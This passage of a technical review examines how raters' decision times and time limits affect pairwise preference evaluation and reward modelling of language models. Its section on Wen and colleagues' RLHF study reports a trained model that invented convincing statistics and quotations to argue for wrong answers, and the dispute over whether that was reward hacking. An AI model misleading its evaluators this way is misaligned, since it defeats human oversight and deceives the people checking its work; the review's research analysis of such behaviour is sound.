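The fit estimates $c_1$ from the data. If it is positive, the person decides faster when the options are further apart, and if it is zero, the times carry no information about preference. This is less elegant than deriving both formulas from one process, as the drift-diffusion model does, but that model fixes in advance how closely speed follows preference. Jiang and colleagues found that adding the times and the eye-tracking data brought the fitted model closer to the participants' actual preferences.

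These studies support the general idea that decision times contain usable information. *ResponseRank* (2025) reviews further evidence and complications. But people choosing between phone contracts look at a small table with the same features each time, whereas people comparing two pages of generated text have to read them first.

### Errors in the recorded time

All these methods need the time that the rater spent deciding, but the measured time also includes reading time. Sawarni and colleagues assume that the non-decision time is known and argue that a small mistake in it has only a second-order effect on the rewards, because it cancels out of the correction term $T-\hat m$. The mistake does cancel there, but it remains in the $\hat m$ that multiplies the reward difference, because the time network was trained on the same wrong times.

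If the software subtracts 0.1 units too little from the measured times, a true reward difference of 2 gives an apparent mean time of 0.582 instead of 0.482. The fitted difference is then 0.964/0.582, or 1.66, which is 17 per cent too low. At a true difference of 0.5, the fitted value is 10 per cent too low. Halving the mistake to 0.05 units reduces the 17 per cent error to 9 per cent, so the error shrinks roughly in proportion to the mistake rather than to its square. The orthogonal loss protects against errors in predicting the decision time, but not errors in measuring it.

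Pauses cause a similar problem. In the example with two models and 100 verdicts, suppose one rater leaves the page open for 50 units while answering the door. The total time rises from 92 to about 141, and A's estimated lead falls from 0.5 to 0.33, although no verdict has changed. An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit would stay the same. Sawarni and colleagues cap very long times in their proofs for technical reasons, and the same step is sensible in practice. With a cap of 5 units, A's lead would be 0.48, and under the model only about 0.3 per cent of decisions on even pairs take longer than that. Unlike a time limit, the cap is applied after the rater has decided, so it doesn't affect how they decide.

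Reading time is harder to correct for because it varies from pair to pair. Researchers often treat non-decision time as constant when raters look at images, but with text it may depend on what they have to read. If an evaluator subtracts the same number of seconds from every decision time, the extra time spent reading long responses counts as hesitation, and pairs of long responses will look more evenly matched than they are.

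## Decision time when raters read text and disagree

The drift-diffusion model specifies exactly how decision times shrink as preferences grow stronger, and if that relationship is wrong, the rewards are wrong too. *ResponseRank* (December 2025) presents a method that assumes only that faster verdicts tend to reflect stronger preferences when comparisons are otherwise alike. The method uses the order of the decision times and ignores their exact lengths.

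### Ranking comparisons by speed

The developer first groups the comparisons so that decision times within each group can be fairly compared. For text, a group might contain one rater's verdicts on responses of similar length, so the method never compares a slow reader's times with a fast reader's. The method then ranks the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest.

The reward model then trains on these rankings with the Plackett–Luce formula, except that the ranked items are whole comparisons instead of responses. Let $s_j$ be the reward that the model gives the winner of the $j$-th fastest comparison, minus the reward it gives the loser. The probability of a ranking of $k$ comparisons is

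$$P = \prod_{j=1}^{k}\frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{s_j}+\dots+e^{s_k}+1}.$$

The 1 in the denominator comes from an imaginary extra item that has a fixed score of zero and always ranks last. The model learns which response won from this item, because a comparison is likely to rank above it only if the winner gets the higher reward. The model learns which reward differences should be larger from the order of the real comparisons. For a group with a single comparison, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry, so verdicts without a usable decision time can go into the same training run.

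Suppose a group has two comparisons and both reward differences are zero when training starts. Bradley–Terry pushes both differences up equally, with a log-likelihood slope of 0.5 for each. The ranking formula also pushes both up, but with a slope of 0.67 for the faster comparison and 0.17 for the slower one. If both differences were 1, Bradley–Terry would still push both up, but the ranking formula would push the slower comparison's difference down.

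### Tests with simulated raters

The researchers first simulated verdicts and decision times from a known reward. In one setting, both came from the drift-diffusion model. In another, the verdicts followed Bradley–Terry and the times scattered around a fixed curve that falls as the reward difference grows. The simulated raters belonged to five groups, and in the main test the researchers multiplied each group's times by a random factor, so that some raters were faster than others. The table shows the percentage of held-out verdicts that each method predicted correctly, averaged over 100 runs with 50 training comparisons each.

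| Method | Drift-diffusion, speeds differ | Fixed curve, speeds differ | Drift-diffusion, equal speeds | Fixed curve, equal speeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, verdicts only | 76.3 | 76.9 | 75.8 | 76.0 |
| Ranking within groups | 77.7 | 80.8 | 78.0 | 80.7 |
| Ranking across all groups | 69.9 | 71.0 | 76.0 | 80.6 |
| Ranking, shuffled times | 67.2 | 67.3 | 68.4 | 68.3 |
| Regression on times | 71.4 | 64.8 | 76.3 | 81.8 |
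| Regression, shuffled times | 67.1 | 57.9 | 72.3 | 71.4 |

Regression predicts the decision time from the reward difference. The researchers gave it the curve that had generated the times in the fixed-curve setting, where it was the best method when all groups were equally fast. When speeds differed, it fell 12 points below Bradley–Terry. Ranking within groups beat Bradley–Terry in all four columns, though by only 1 to 2 points when the data came from the drift-diffusion model. When speeds differed, ranking within groups needed 61 to 83 per cent of the data to match Bradley–Terry, a range that includes a third setting without noise.

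Grouping is essential when speeds differ. The paper's text describes the ungrouped version as slightly above the Bradley–Terry baseline, but in its tables it scores 4 to 6 points below. Shuffling the times lowers accuracy by about 9 points. The researchers take this as a sign of robustness because accuracy stays above chance, but a developer whose recorded times contain no information would get much better results by ignoring them.

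### Tests on real text

For real text, the researchers used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 raters judged 10,461 pairs of responses, with four verdicts per pair. They drew one verdict per pair at random, dropped ties, and trained reward models starting from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They grouped comparisons by rater and by eight length ranges, and put at most two comparisons in each ranking to limit the effect of noisy decision times. Besides decision time, they tried ranking by raters' stated strength of preference ("clear" or "slight") and by how far the four raters agreed. They tested the models on RewardBench and its harder successor, RewardBench 2, and averaged the scores over 30 runs.

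| Training | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 78.4 | 52.6 |
| Ranked by decision time | 74.0 | 47.2 |
| Ranked at random | 76.3 | 47.7 |
| Ranked by stated strength | 79.2 | 53.2 |
| Ranked by agreement | 80.0 | 55.6 |

Ranking by decision time did no better than ranking at random, and both were about 5 points worse than Bradley–Terry on RewardBench 2. The researchers used random rankings here instead of shuffled times, and did not try regression on text. Ranking by agreement beat Bradley–Terry even with two comparisons per ranking, so the small size of the rankings does not explain the result. The problem seems to be the recorded times. MultiPref's raters also judged helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, stated how strong their preference was and gave reasons, and the recorded time covers all of this. A rater with a clear preference may take longer because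 they have more reasons to write down.

On held-out MultiPref pairs, the models trained on decision times predicted 72.4 per cent of majority verdicts, and those trained on random rankings predicted 72.2 per cent. Bradley–Terry reached 74.2 per cent after two passes through the data but only 70.9 per cent after three, which suggests that it overfitted in the third. Training on any ranking, even a random one, partly prevents this overfitting, probably because it stops all the reward differences from growing together.

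*ResponseRank* reports that the version using agreement matched Bradley–Terry with about 30 per cent fewer pairs. However, measuring agreement took four verdicts per pair, so this version used 2.8 times as many verdicts in total. A fair comparison would also train Bradley–Terry on all four verdicts for each pair.

### Why a fast verdict on text is ambiguous

A rater may decide quickly because one response is clearly better, because the responses are short, because the rater has had practice, or because the rater skimmed or guessed. Suppose a rater reads four words a second, then takes ten seconds to choose between equally good responses and five seconds when one is clearly better. An even pair with 200 words in total takes 60 seconds and a clear-cut pair with 300 words takes 80, so the method would rank the clear-cut pair as the weaker preference. A difference of 20 words cancels the five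 seconds saved by a clear preference. Grouping by length reduces this problem, but lengths still vary within each of the eight ranges.

Subtracting an estimated reading time doesn't fully correct decision times, because how much raters read depends on what they think of the text. In the mouse-tracking study by de Langis and colleagues, raters skipped more words in the response they rejected. A rater who abandons a bad response after one paragraph because of a strong preference can take as long as a bored rater who skims both responses.

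Practice gradually makes raters faster. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students, all native speakers of Setswana, labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets. The median gap between a student's consecutive labels fell from about 20 seconds in the training batch to under 9 seconds by the sixth main batch. If raters of response pairs sped up this much while their preferences stayed the same, an evaluator who divided mean verdicts by mean times would conclude that the preferences had more than doubled in strength. Under the ranking method, a rater's late verdicts would look stronger than the early ones.

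Grouping by session as well could help, but it would make the groups too small. Excluding ties and the test set, MultiPref has roughly 5,800 training comparisons across 1,816 combinations of rater and length range, or about three per group. Splitting each group into early and late verdicts would leave many comparisons with nothing to rank them against.

Random guesses bias some methods more than others. Suppose the true reward difference is 1 and the drift-diffusion model's bounds are at ±1, but a fifth of the verdicts are random clicks after 0.05 time units. A fit to the verdicts alone estimates the difference as 0.71. Dividing the mean verdict by the mean time gives 0.98, because the random clicks cancel out and add almost nothing to the total time. The ranking method does badly if a rater sometimes guesses and sometimes reads, because it treats that rater's fast guesses as the strongest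 preferences.

### Does speed predict agreement?

Abdulmumin and colleagues found no sign that fast verdicts agreed less with other raters' verdicts, as they should if most were careless. The gaps before labels had almost the same distribution whether all three students agreed on a tweet, two agreed or none did. Agreement fell during the project, from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the seventh, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the students sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement was stable, and agreement dropped most between the fourth and fifth, after their speed had levelled off.

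The researchers suspect that two of the students had begun to label without much thought, because the average run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9. This is weak evidence, since a random sequence with the dataset's final mix of labels would have an average run of about 1.6, and a change in the mix of tweets could explain the rest.

The best predictor of agreement was how close in time the three students labelled the same tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labels came within a minute and 0.65 when they were more than a day apart. The researchers attribute the difference to shared context and similar energy levels. But students who label the same tweet within a minute of one another may be sitting together and talking, in which case their near-perfect agreement is weak evidence of quality.

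The study doesn't rule out that extremely fast labels are worse, because the median gap would hardly change if one label in twenty were a two-second guess. The students also gave single labels to short tweets, where there is little to skip. Care may matter for longer text. When graduate students rejudged Arena comparisons, they clearly agreed more with one another than with ordinary visitors for one pair of models, though their fact-checking may explain this as well as the extra time.

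Deleting the fastest tenth of verdicts removes guesses, but it also removes the easiest comparisons, where raters were quick because one response was plainly bad. Evaluators therefore need to check any cut-off based on speed against comparisons whose correct answer is known.

### When raters want different things

Even perfectly measured decision times can mislead an evaluator who pools raters with different preferences. Suppose all raters follow the drift-diffusion model with bounds at ±1, but 60 per cent prefer response A by a reward difference of 1 and the other 40 per cent prefer response B by 3.

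| Group | Share of raters | Preference for A | A wins | Mean verdict | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer A | 60% | 1 | 88.1% | 0.762 | 0.762 |
| Prefer B | 40% | −3 | 0.2% | −0.995 | 0.332 |
| All raters | 100% | −0.6 | 52.9% | 0.059 | 0.590 |

A wins 53 per cent of the verdicts, a lead of about 20 points on the 400-point scale, although the average preference favours B by 0.6. More verdicts would not reveal this, because the same 53 per cent could come from a population in which everyone prefers A by 0.06. Decision times distinguish the two populations, since the mean time would be about 1.00 instead of 0.59 if everyone were nearly indifferent.

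Dividing the pooled mean verdict by the pooled mean time still favours A, since 0.059/0.590 is 0.10. Within each group, the mean verdict equals the preference multiplied by the mean time, so the pooled ratio is an average of the preferences weighted by the time raters spend. Raters with stronger preferences decide faster and therefore get less weight. A's supporters are less sure, so they take 77.5 per cent of the total time, and the ratio is 0.775 × 1 − 0.225 × 3 = 0.10.

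### Recovering the average preference

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, from May 2026, solves this by weighting each verdict according to its own decision time. Let $Y$ be 1 if A wins and −1 if B wins. The estimated average preference is the mean of $Y\,w(T)$ over all verdicts, and with bounds at ±1 the weight is

$$w(t)=\frac{\displaystyle\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\left(\frac{(2k+1)^2}{t}-1\right)e^{-(2k+1)^2/(2t)}}{\displaystyle\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}(-1)^k(2k+1)\,e^{-(2k+1)^2/(2t)}}.$$

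For decisions faster than about half a time unit, only the first term in each sum matters, and the weight is close to $1/t-1$.

| Decision time | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 9.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.16 | 0.004 |

The paper proves that for a rater with any reward difference $\Delta$, the expected value of $Y\,w(T)$ is exactly $\Delta$, and that no other smooth weight has this property. A single verdict therefore gives a very noisy but unbiased estimate of the rater's reward difference, and the average over a mixed population is an unbiased estimate of the population's mean difference. In the example, A's supporters contribute 0.6 × 1 and B's supporters 0.4 × (−3), so the mean is −0.6. With 100 verdicts, the standard error is about 0.28. The evaluator doesn't need to know who the raters are or get more than one verdict from each.

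The width of the bounds is usually unknown. To estimate it, the researchers take the average $L(\lambda)$ of $e^{-\lambda T}$ over all verdicts, for some large number $\lambda$, and compute

$$\hat a = \frac{\ln L(\lambda)-\ln L(4\lambda)}{\sqrt{2\lambda}}.$$

When $\lambda$ is large, $L(\lambda)$ depends almost entirely on the fastest verdicts. Very fast verdicts are rarer when the bounds are wide, whatever the raters prefer, so we can infer the width from their frequency.

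This works only if all raters have the same bounds. The researchers prove that if the bounds vary, their basic estimate converges to the narrowest bounds in the population, so a few hasty raters can distort the weights for everyone. A hasty rater also gets too much influence. If the evaluator assumes bounds at ±1 and a rater who prefers A by 1 has bounds at ±0.5, that rater's verdicts count on average as a preference of about 3.1. If the raters belong to known groups, such as users of different rating interfaces, the evaluator can estimate the bounds separately for each group.

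Random clicks cancel on average, but they are a problem here too because a click after 0.05 time units has a weight of 19. If one in twenty verdicts in the example were such a click, an evaluator who knew the bounds would still need about three times as many verdicts for the same precision.

The theory also assumes that raters start deciding at once. An extension allows for a fixed delay and estimates its length from the data, but the case where the delay varies between raters or pairs remains unsolved. For long responses, the researchers suggest adding a feature such as length to the reward difference. This may not be enough, because that term pushes the rater towards one response, whereas reading delays the verdict whichever response wins.

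In simulations, the researchers compared their method with a Bradley–Terry fit that used the true bounds. They drew the raters' preferences from several distributions, both for a single pair and for responses described by four features. The Bradley–Terry fit's error levelled off as the data grew, while the new method's error kept shrinking. Using estimated bounds instead of the true ones made the results only moderately worse.

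The test on real people used 13,793 choices by 98 participants between a smaller amount of money today and a larger amount later, a dataset that Echenique and colleagues had analysed earlier. The researchers fitted a separate Bradley–Terry model to each participant, averaged the fits, and checked how closely each method recovered the direction of that average from a pooled, anonymous sample. With 5,000 choices, the cosine similarity was about 0.998 with decision times and 0.994 without, which correspond to errors of roughly 4 and 6 degrees. Decision times therefore improved the estimate, but the error was already small without them. The choices also involved only two features, money and delay, and hardly any reading.

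The average preference may not be the right target. Most raters in the example prefer A, so an evaluator who gives each rater an equal vote would rank A first. The average lets a minority with strong preferences outweigh that majority. It also uses speed to compare how strongly different people feel, which is fair only if quick and slow deciders set the same bounds.

### Predicting the verdicts of a new rater

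A reward model can instead treat raters' preferences separately and adapt to each person. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies a transformer that sees a few of a new rater's verdicts and predicts the next one without retraining. The researchers prove that with verdicts alone, some errors remain even after unlimited examples and perfect training. They report that adding decision times removes this bias and makes predictions more robust for unfamiliar raters, in experiments with simulated and real human decisions.

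The bias arises because the network multiplies a summary of the rater's verdicts by fixed numbers, but the mean verdict is not proportional to the reward difference. With a single feature, a rater whose reward difference between two responses is 1 has a mean verdict of 0.46, so the network must multiply it by 2.16 to recover the difference. For a new rater with a difference of 4, the mean verdict is 0.96, and the same multiplication gives only 2.1. The network then predicts that this rater will pick the better response 89 per cent of the time, when the true rate is 98 per cent. Decision times presumably help because the mean verdict divided by the mean time is proportional to the reward difference, so a fixed multiplication can recover it.

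The researchers call adaptation from verdicts alone "fundamentally impossible", even with expressive transformers, but their proof covers only a one-layer network with linear attention. Given enough data, an ordinary logistic regression on the new rater's verdicts would recover the gaps in both examples, and a deeper network might learn to do the same. Decision times are still useful when each rater gives only a few verdicts, provided the times measure the decision and not the reading.

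## Raters who have only minutes to judge

Decision times are useful only if raters answer when they have made up their minds. A time limit, whether set by a rule or by the workload, forces some of them to answer earlier. If those raters guess, the gaps between the models' fitted scores shrink. If they judge by tone or length instead, the worse model can rank higher.

### Three minutes for a text, ten for a program

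Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a language model's wrong responses harder to spot. RLHF trains a model to write responses that a reward model scores highly. Raters judged responses from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

For the reading task, the researchers used QuALITY, a dataset of questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens. They kept two options for each question, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The language model picked an option and argued for it, and the rater then had three minutes to decide which option was right. Raters could see the passage, but reading all of it at a normal pace would take about 15 minutes. For the programming task, the language model wrote solutions to problems from the APPS dataset. Raters had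 ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run it on their own test cases.

Thirty-five freelancers hired through Upwork judged the reading task. Most said they were teachers, writers, editors or students. Ten students, mainly of computer science and electronic engineering, judged the programs. The researchers had started with 45 and 20 people, respectively, and removed the weakest after a trial round, so these raters were probably better than average.

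Raters earned $3 for a correct verdict on the reading task and $1.50 for a wrong one. On the programming task they also stated their confidence. Full confidence paid $9 for a correct verdict and $1 for a wrong one, 75 per cent confidence paid $4 and $2, and "unsure" paid $2. A rater with no idea would therefore average $5 by claiming full confidence and $3 by claiming 75 per cent. Wen and colleagues advise against reading the stated confidence as a probability.

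In the table, a false positive is a wrong response that the rater accepted as correct. All figures are percentages, measured before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | False positives | All wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, reward model for this task | 41.0 → 65.1 | 42.9 → 58.5 |
| QuALITY, reward model from Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7 → 70.2 | 40.8 → 48.2 |
| APPS, two simplest tests passed | 29.6 → 47.9 | 31.3 → 45.7 |

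False positives rose by 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY and 18.3 on APPS, though the paper's abstract gives these figures as per cent. The relative increases were 59 and 62 per cent. Raters also accepted a larger share of all responses after the model was trained, by 6 to 14 percentage points, although the share that were correct barely rose.

The size of the increase is uncertain because the false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, about 100 per task. If each response got one verdict, the 24-point rise has a standard error of about 7 points. A few gullible raters are unlikely to explain the rise, since 71 to 90 per cent of raters, depending on the setting, made more errors on the trained model's responses.

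After the model was trained with the reward model built for the task, raters got 58.5 per cent of their verdicts wrong, which is worse than chance. Part of this comes from the scoring, which counted "unsure" as a rejection and so as an error whenever the response was correct. But the raters' comments suggest that the model's arguments also misled them. The trained model invented convincing statistics and quotations, and it argued consistently for the wrong option, whereas the earlier version sometimes contradicted itself.

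The trained model's programs were more tangled, so raters relied on their own tests. In one case the trained model's wrong program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the official ones. The untrained model's program passed 58.3 per cent of the official tests, yet often failed the first test a rater tried. Raters put no less effort into judging the trained model's responses; they used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and their average time on programs rose from 540 to 558 seconds, out of 600.

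### The dispute over the training

In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that bugs in the code may explain much of this result. The reward model for the reading task was never given the passage, so it could reward answers only for being plausible, not for being correct. The language model received only the beginning of the passage during training, because the software cut the text to 482 tokens. GPT-4o, asked to check the shortened passages, judged that 86 to 88 per cent of them did not contain enough to settle the question. A model without that information can do little except guess and then argue well. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained model chose the same option about 98 per cent of the time.

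They found milder problems in the programming task. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that raters found hard to follow.

Chandna and colleagues corrected one of the three settings, the reading task with the reward model from Chatbot Arena votes. They gave both models the whole passage, replaced Llama 2 7B with Llama 3.1 8B, which accepts longer texts, and had the language model reason before it answered. They also rewrote the reward model's prompt. Accuracy then rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52 to about 50.

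They conclude that the original model's reward hacking, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell, was "entirely due" to the missing text. Their own check contradicts this. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but the reward hacking did not return. The newer language model or the new prompts were therefore enough to stop it. The full passage instead let the model learn to answer correctly.

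According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers consider the limited information part of the design, because people who evaluate responses also work with limited information. In their reply, the original researchers say they withheld the passage to imitate a person who has too little time to check every response against a long article. They add that many companies train on shortened inputs, and that they never prompted the model to deceive people or directly rewarded it for doing so.

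The comparison with a hurried person is only partly convincing. A reward model without the passage corresponds to a rater who has no time to read any of it, while the raters in the study had three minutes. The human verdicts used for the task-specific reward model also came from people without a time limit. It was also easy to miss that the reward model didn't receive the passage, because an appendix table omits the passage from both models' inputs, even though the language model received part of it.

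Both sides agree that the quality of the reward matters. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for correct answers instead, accuracy improved and false positives rose much less. Chandna and colleagues also accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback. But they object that the experiment is little guide to how often it happens in ordinary training.

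Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests on people, so their critique does not change the finding about raters' errors. Raters who had the passage and three minutes to judge accepted about two thirds of the wrong responses, regardless of how those responses came to be misleading. The corrected model is still wrong in 28 per cent of cases, and it is unknown whether raters would be fooled by those errors too.

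The study is indirect evidence about ranking models, because raters judged one response at a time, and judged whether it was correct, not whether it was safe. A second response might have helped them, because a contradiction between two responses shows where to look in the passage. Each task had a single time limit, so the study cannot show how many errors were due to lack of time. The QuALITY questions can be answered with enough reading, since groups of three to five people without a time limit had determined the correct options. However, those people were not shown a persuasive argument for the wrong option.

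### What a time limit does to the fitted gap

Suppose a share $f$ of raters finish in time and follow the true gap $d$ between two models. The others pick the better model with probability $q$. The better model's overall win rate is then

$$P = f\,\sigma(d) + (1-f)\,q,$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic curve, and an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit estimates the gap as $\ln\bigl(P/(1-P)\bigr)$.

Suppose half the raters finish and the rest guess at random, so $f$ and $q$ are both 0.5. With a true gap of 2, the better model wins 88 per cent of the finished comparisons but only 69 per cent overall. The fitted gap is then 0.80 instead of 2, or 139 Elo points instead of 347. The order of the models stays the same, since random guesses alone cannot push the better model's win rate below one half.

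Large gaps shrink the most. A true gap of 1 is fitted as 0.47, and a true gap of 4 as 1.05. Even a model that won every finished comparison would win only 75 per cent overall, so no fitted gap could exceed 1.10, or 191 Elo points.

As with careless raters, guessing can still change the order if it affects some pairs more than others. Suppose A leads C by 2 and B leads C by 1, but A's responses are so long that only half the raters finish reading them and the rest guess. If raters compare A and B only with C, A's lead over C appears as 0.80, which is less than B's lead of 1, so B ranks first.

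The outcome is worse if raters who run out of time follow a surface cue, such as a confident tone. Say 30 per cent finish, and the cue favours the worse model 80 per cent of the time. The better model then wins

$$0.3 \times 0.881 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.404$$

of the comparisons, which puts it 67 points behind. Neither more verdicts nor a larger true gap would help, because even a model that won every finished comparison would win just 44 per cent overall.

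The order is correct only if more than $(0.5-q)/(\sigma(d)-q)$ of the raters finish:

| Raters who run out of time pick the better model | True gap 1 | True gap 2 | True gap 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of the time | 30% | 21% | 17% |
| 20% of the time | 56% | 44% | 38% |
| Never | 68% | 57% | 51% |

An evaluator cannot tell from the verdicts alone whether raters ran out of time. A win rate of 40.4 per cent could equally come from raters who all finished and slightly preferred the other model, so the evaluator needs a record of who did not finish.

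The formula uses the same $f$ for every prompt, but raters finish clear pairs sooner, so a time limit harms judgements of close pairs more. It also assumes that raters either finish as usual or don't finish at all, but many will work faster and settle for less evidence. The drift-diffusion model represents this as narrower bounds, which leave the order unchanged if all raters narrow them equally.

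### What to do with timed-out verdicts

Discarding the verdicts of raters who ran out of time would recover the true gap of 2 in both examples, using half of the verdicts in the first and 30 per cent in the second. This relies on the formula's assumption that the finished verdicts are a random sample. The drift-diffusion model supports this assumption for a single pair of responses, because in that model fast and slow verdicts are equally likely to favour the better response.

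Verdicts finished under a time limit are not a random sample, because raters finish clear pairs more often than even ones. Suppose A leads B by 4 in log-odds on half the prompts and the two are equal on the rest. Without a time limit, A would lead by 183 Elo points overall. Now suppose that, with a limit, 90 per cent of raters finish the clear pairs and 30 per cent finish the even ones. Discarding the unfinished verdicts leaves mostly clear pairs and raises A's lead to 318 points. If the raters who run out of time guess at random and their verdicts are kept, the lead is 161 points, which is much closer to 183.

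Discarding unfinished comparisons can also reverse the order. For example, suppose A leads B by 2 on prompts that need long responses and trails by 1 on short ones, with equal numbers of each. All raters finish the short pairs, but only 30 per cent finish the long ones.

| Treatment of timed-out verdicts | A's win rate | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 57.5% | 52 points |
| Keep them, if raters guessed | 44.2% | −41 points |
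| Count them as half a win each | 44.2% | −41 points |
| Discard them | 41.0% | −63 points |
| Discard them and weight the rest by length | 57.5% | 52 points |

The time limit hides A's advantage on long prompts, and discarding unfinished pairs makes this worse by removing most of those prompts from the data. The weighted fit counts each finished verdict on a long pair 3.3 times. As with skipped pairs, weighting works only if the evaluator has recorded whatever made raters slow. It is again safer to send a random sample of the unfinished pairs to other raters, without a time limit.

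A record of timed-out verdicts also misses raters who click just before the time is up. Raters in Wen and colleagues' reading task typically used the whole three minutes, so even a verdict entered in time may have come from someone who hadn't finished checking. It would be better to ask raters whether they had finished, and to pay them the same if they say no.

### Experiments that varied the time limit

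Evaluators set time limits to get more verdicts per hour, but they gain no information from a limit that merely interrupts raters. Suppose raters need 60 seconds on average, with times that follow an exponential distribution. A limit of 42 seconds lets half of them finish and cuts the average time to 30 seconds. The evaluator gets twice as many verdicts per hour, but if half are guesses, each verdict provides on average only a quarter as much information for telling two close models apart. An hour of rating then yields half as much information as it would without a limit. Discarding the guesses only restores the original level. A limit helps only if it makes raters work faster without making them much less accurate.

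*The Effects of Time Constraints and Document Excerpts on Relevance Assessing Behavior* (Rahbariasl, 2018) reports roughly this result for a simpler task. Forty-eight people, nearly all students, judged whether documents were relevant to a topic such as black bear attacks or railway accidents. Each judged 120 documents, half of them relevant, with time limits of 15, 30 and 60 seconds. They saw the full document half the time and a one-paragraph excerpt the other half. When time ran out, the document disappeared, but the participant still had to answer.

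| | 15 seconds | 30 seconds | 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time used | 9.0 s | 12.3 s | 17.0 s |
| Time ran out | 18% | 7% | 2% |
| Correct verdicts | 70% | 70% | 72% |
| Relevant documents accepted | 68% | 64% | 64% |
| Irrelevant documents accepted | 30% | 26% | 23% |
| Sensitivity, $d'$ | 1.12 | 1.19 | 1.29 |

Rahbariasl found no statistically significant difference in accuracy and concludes that time limits have little effect on quality. *Time-Limits and Summaries for Faster Relevance Assessing* (2019), a published study of the same design with 60 participants, reaches the same conclusion for limits as short as 15 seconds. However, the kind of error changed. With less time, participants accepted more irrelevant documents, a highly significant increase. Overall accuracy stayed almost level because they also accepted slightly more relevant ones.

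Pairwise verdicts would be partly protected from this, because a rater's leniency towards everything cancels out, just as severity does. The loss of sensitivity would remain. Sensitivity is measured by $d'$, the distance between relevant and irrelevant documents in standard deviations of the rater's impression. When $d'$ is zero, the rater is guessing.

For full documents, $d'$ fell from 1.27 when participants had 60 seconds to 1.01 when they had 15. Under Thurstone's simplest assumptions, a rater comparing a relevant document with an irrelevant one would pick the relevant one 76 per cent of the time instead of 82, and the fitted gap between the two documents would shrink from about 258 points to 203. But participants worked 2.3 times as fast with the shorter limit, and the information in a set of judgements grows roughly with their number times the square of $d'$. The 15-second limit therefore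 gave about 45 per cent more information per hour. This figure is rough, because the overall change in $d'$ could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

Short limits did little harm here because the task rarely needed more time. Participants given 60 seconds used only 17 on average. A reader can often tell within a few sentences whether an article is about railway accidents, but not whether an argument about a long story is sound. Wen and colleagues' raters used all the time they had, so cutting their three minutes to one would probably do far more harm.

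A time limit can improve verdicts. Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, compared several kinds of limit with no limit, using paid workers on the CrowdFlower platform. Limits brought the workers' verdicts closer to those of professional assessors, and 25 to 30 seconds per document gave the best results. Limits may help by keeping paid workers from getting distracted while the page is open. If so, the benefit depends on how attentive the raters already are.

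Krishna, Hata and colleagues (2016), in *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing*, went further and pushed workers to a speed at which mistakes were certain. The workers gave yes-or-no or category labels in tasks such as checking images and judging the sentiment of a text. Many errors came from reacting late, when the next item might already be on the screen. To correct for this, the researchers estimated the usual delay and showed each worker the items in a different random order, so that late reactions fell on different items each time. The method was often ten times as fast as the conventional approach of having several workers label each item and taking the majority answer.

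This correction works because random ordering makes the errors independent of the items' content. It would not help with raters who follow a surface cue, such as a confident tone, because the cue misleads them in any order. The method is also designed to make positive labels accurate even if it misses some items, because, as *Visual Intelligence through Human Interaction* (2021) explains, there are usually plenty more to label. An evaluator comparing a fixed set of models on difficult prompts cannot replace the missed cases so easily.

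### When the workload sets the limit

Often nobody sets a time limit, but raters have more responses to judge than they can handle. Naito (2026) notes in *Flow-by-Flow* that when $V$ items arrive and each needs $L$ minutes of careful review, reviewers with $C$ minutes in total can review everything carefully only if $V \times L \le C$. Otherwise they must skip some items or spend less time on each.

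Naito cites a study of patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted. After a promotion, examiners searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and those patents were less often valid. The hurried students similarly tended to accept more documents, although a promotion may also change other things, such as how closely a supervisor checks the examiner's work.

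An evaluator must choose between many hurried verdicts and fewer careful ones. Suppose a team has 100 hours for 2,000 pairs, which allows three minutes per pair, but a careful verdict takes ten. The team could judge 600 pairs carefully. With a true gap of 2, it would estimate that the better model leads by about 347 points, with a standard error of 22. If it judged all 2,000 pairs in three minutes each, and its raters behaved as in the earlier example with the surface cue, it would put the better model 67 points behind, with a standard error of only 8. The larger sample would make the wrong ranking look more certain. The team should draw the 600 pairs at random, because choosing the quickest pairs to judge would bring back the bias of discarding timed-out verdicts.

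## Comparing model outputs for safety

Evaluators can also ask raters which of two responses is safer, and fit a Bradley–Terry model to the verdicts. In 2022, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had crowdworkers compare a large number of response pairs for helpfulness or harmlessness. Anthropic trained reward models on the verdicts and published the verdicts as the HH-RLHF dataset.

An ordinary ranking helps people choose the better chatbot, but a safety ranking often has to help them decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

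### Three small models and 984 harmful prompts

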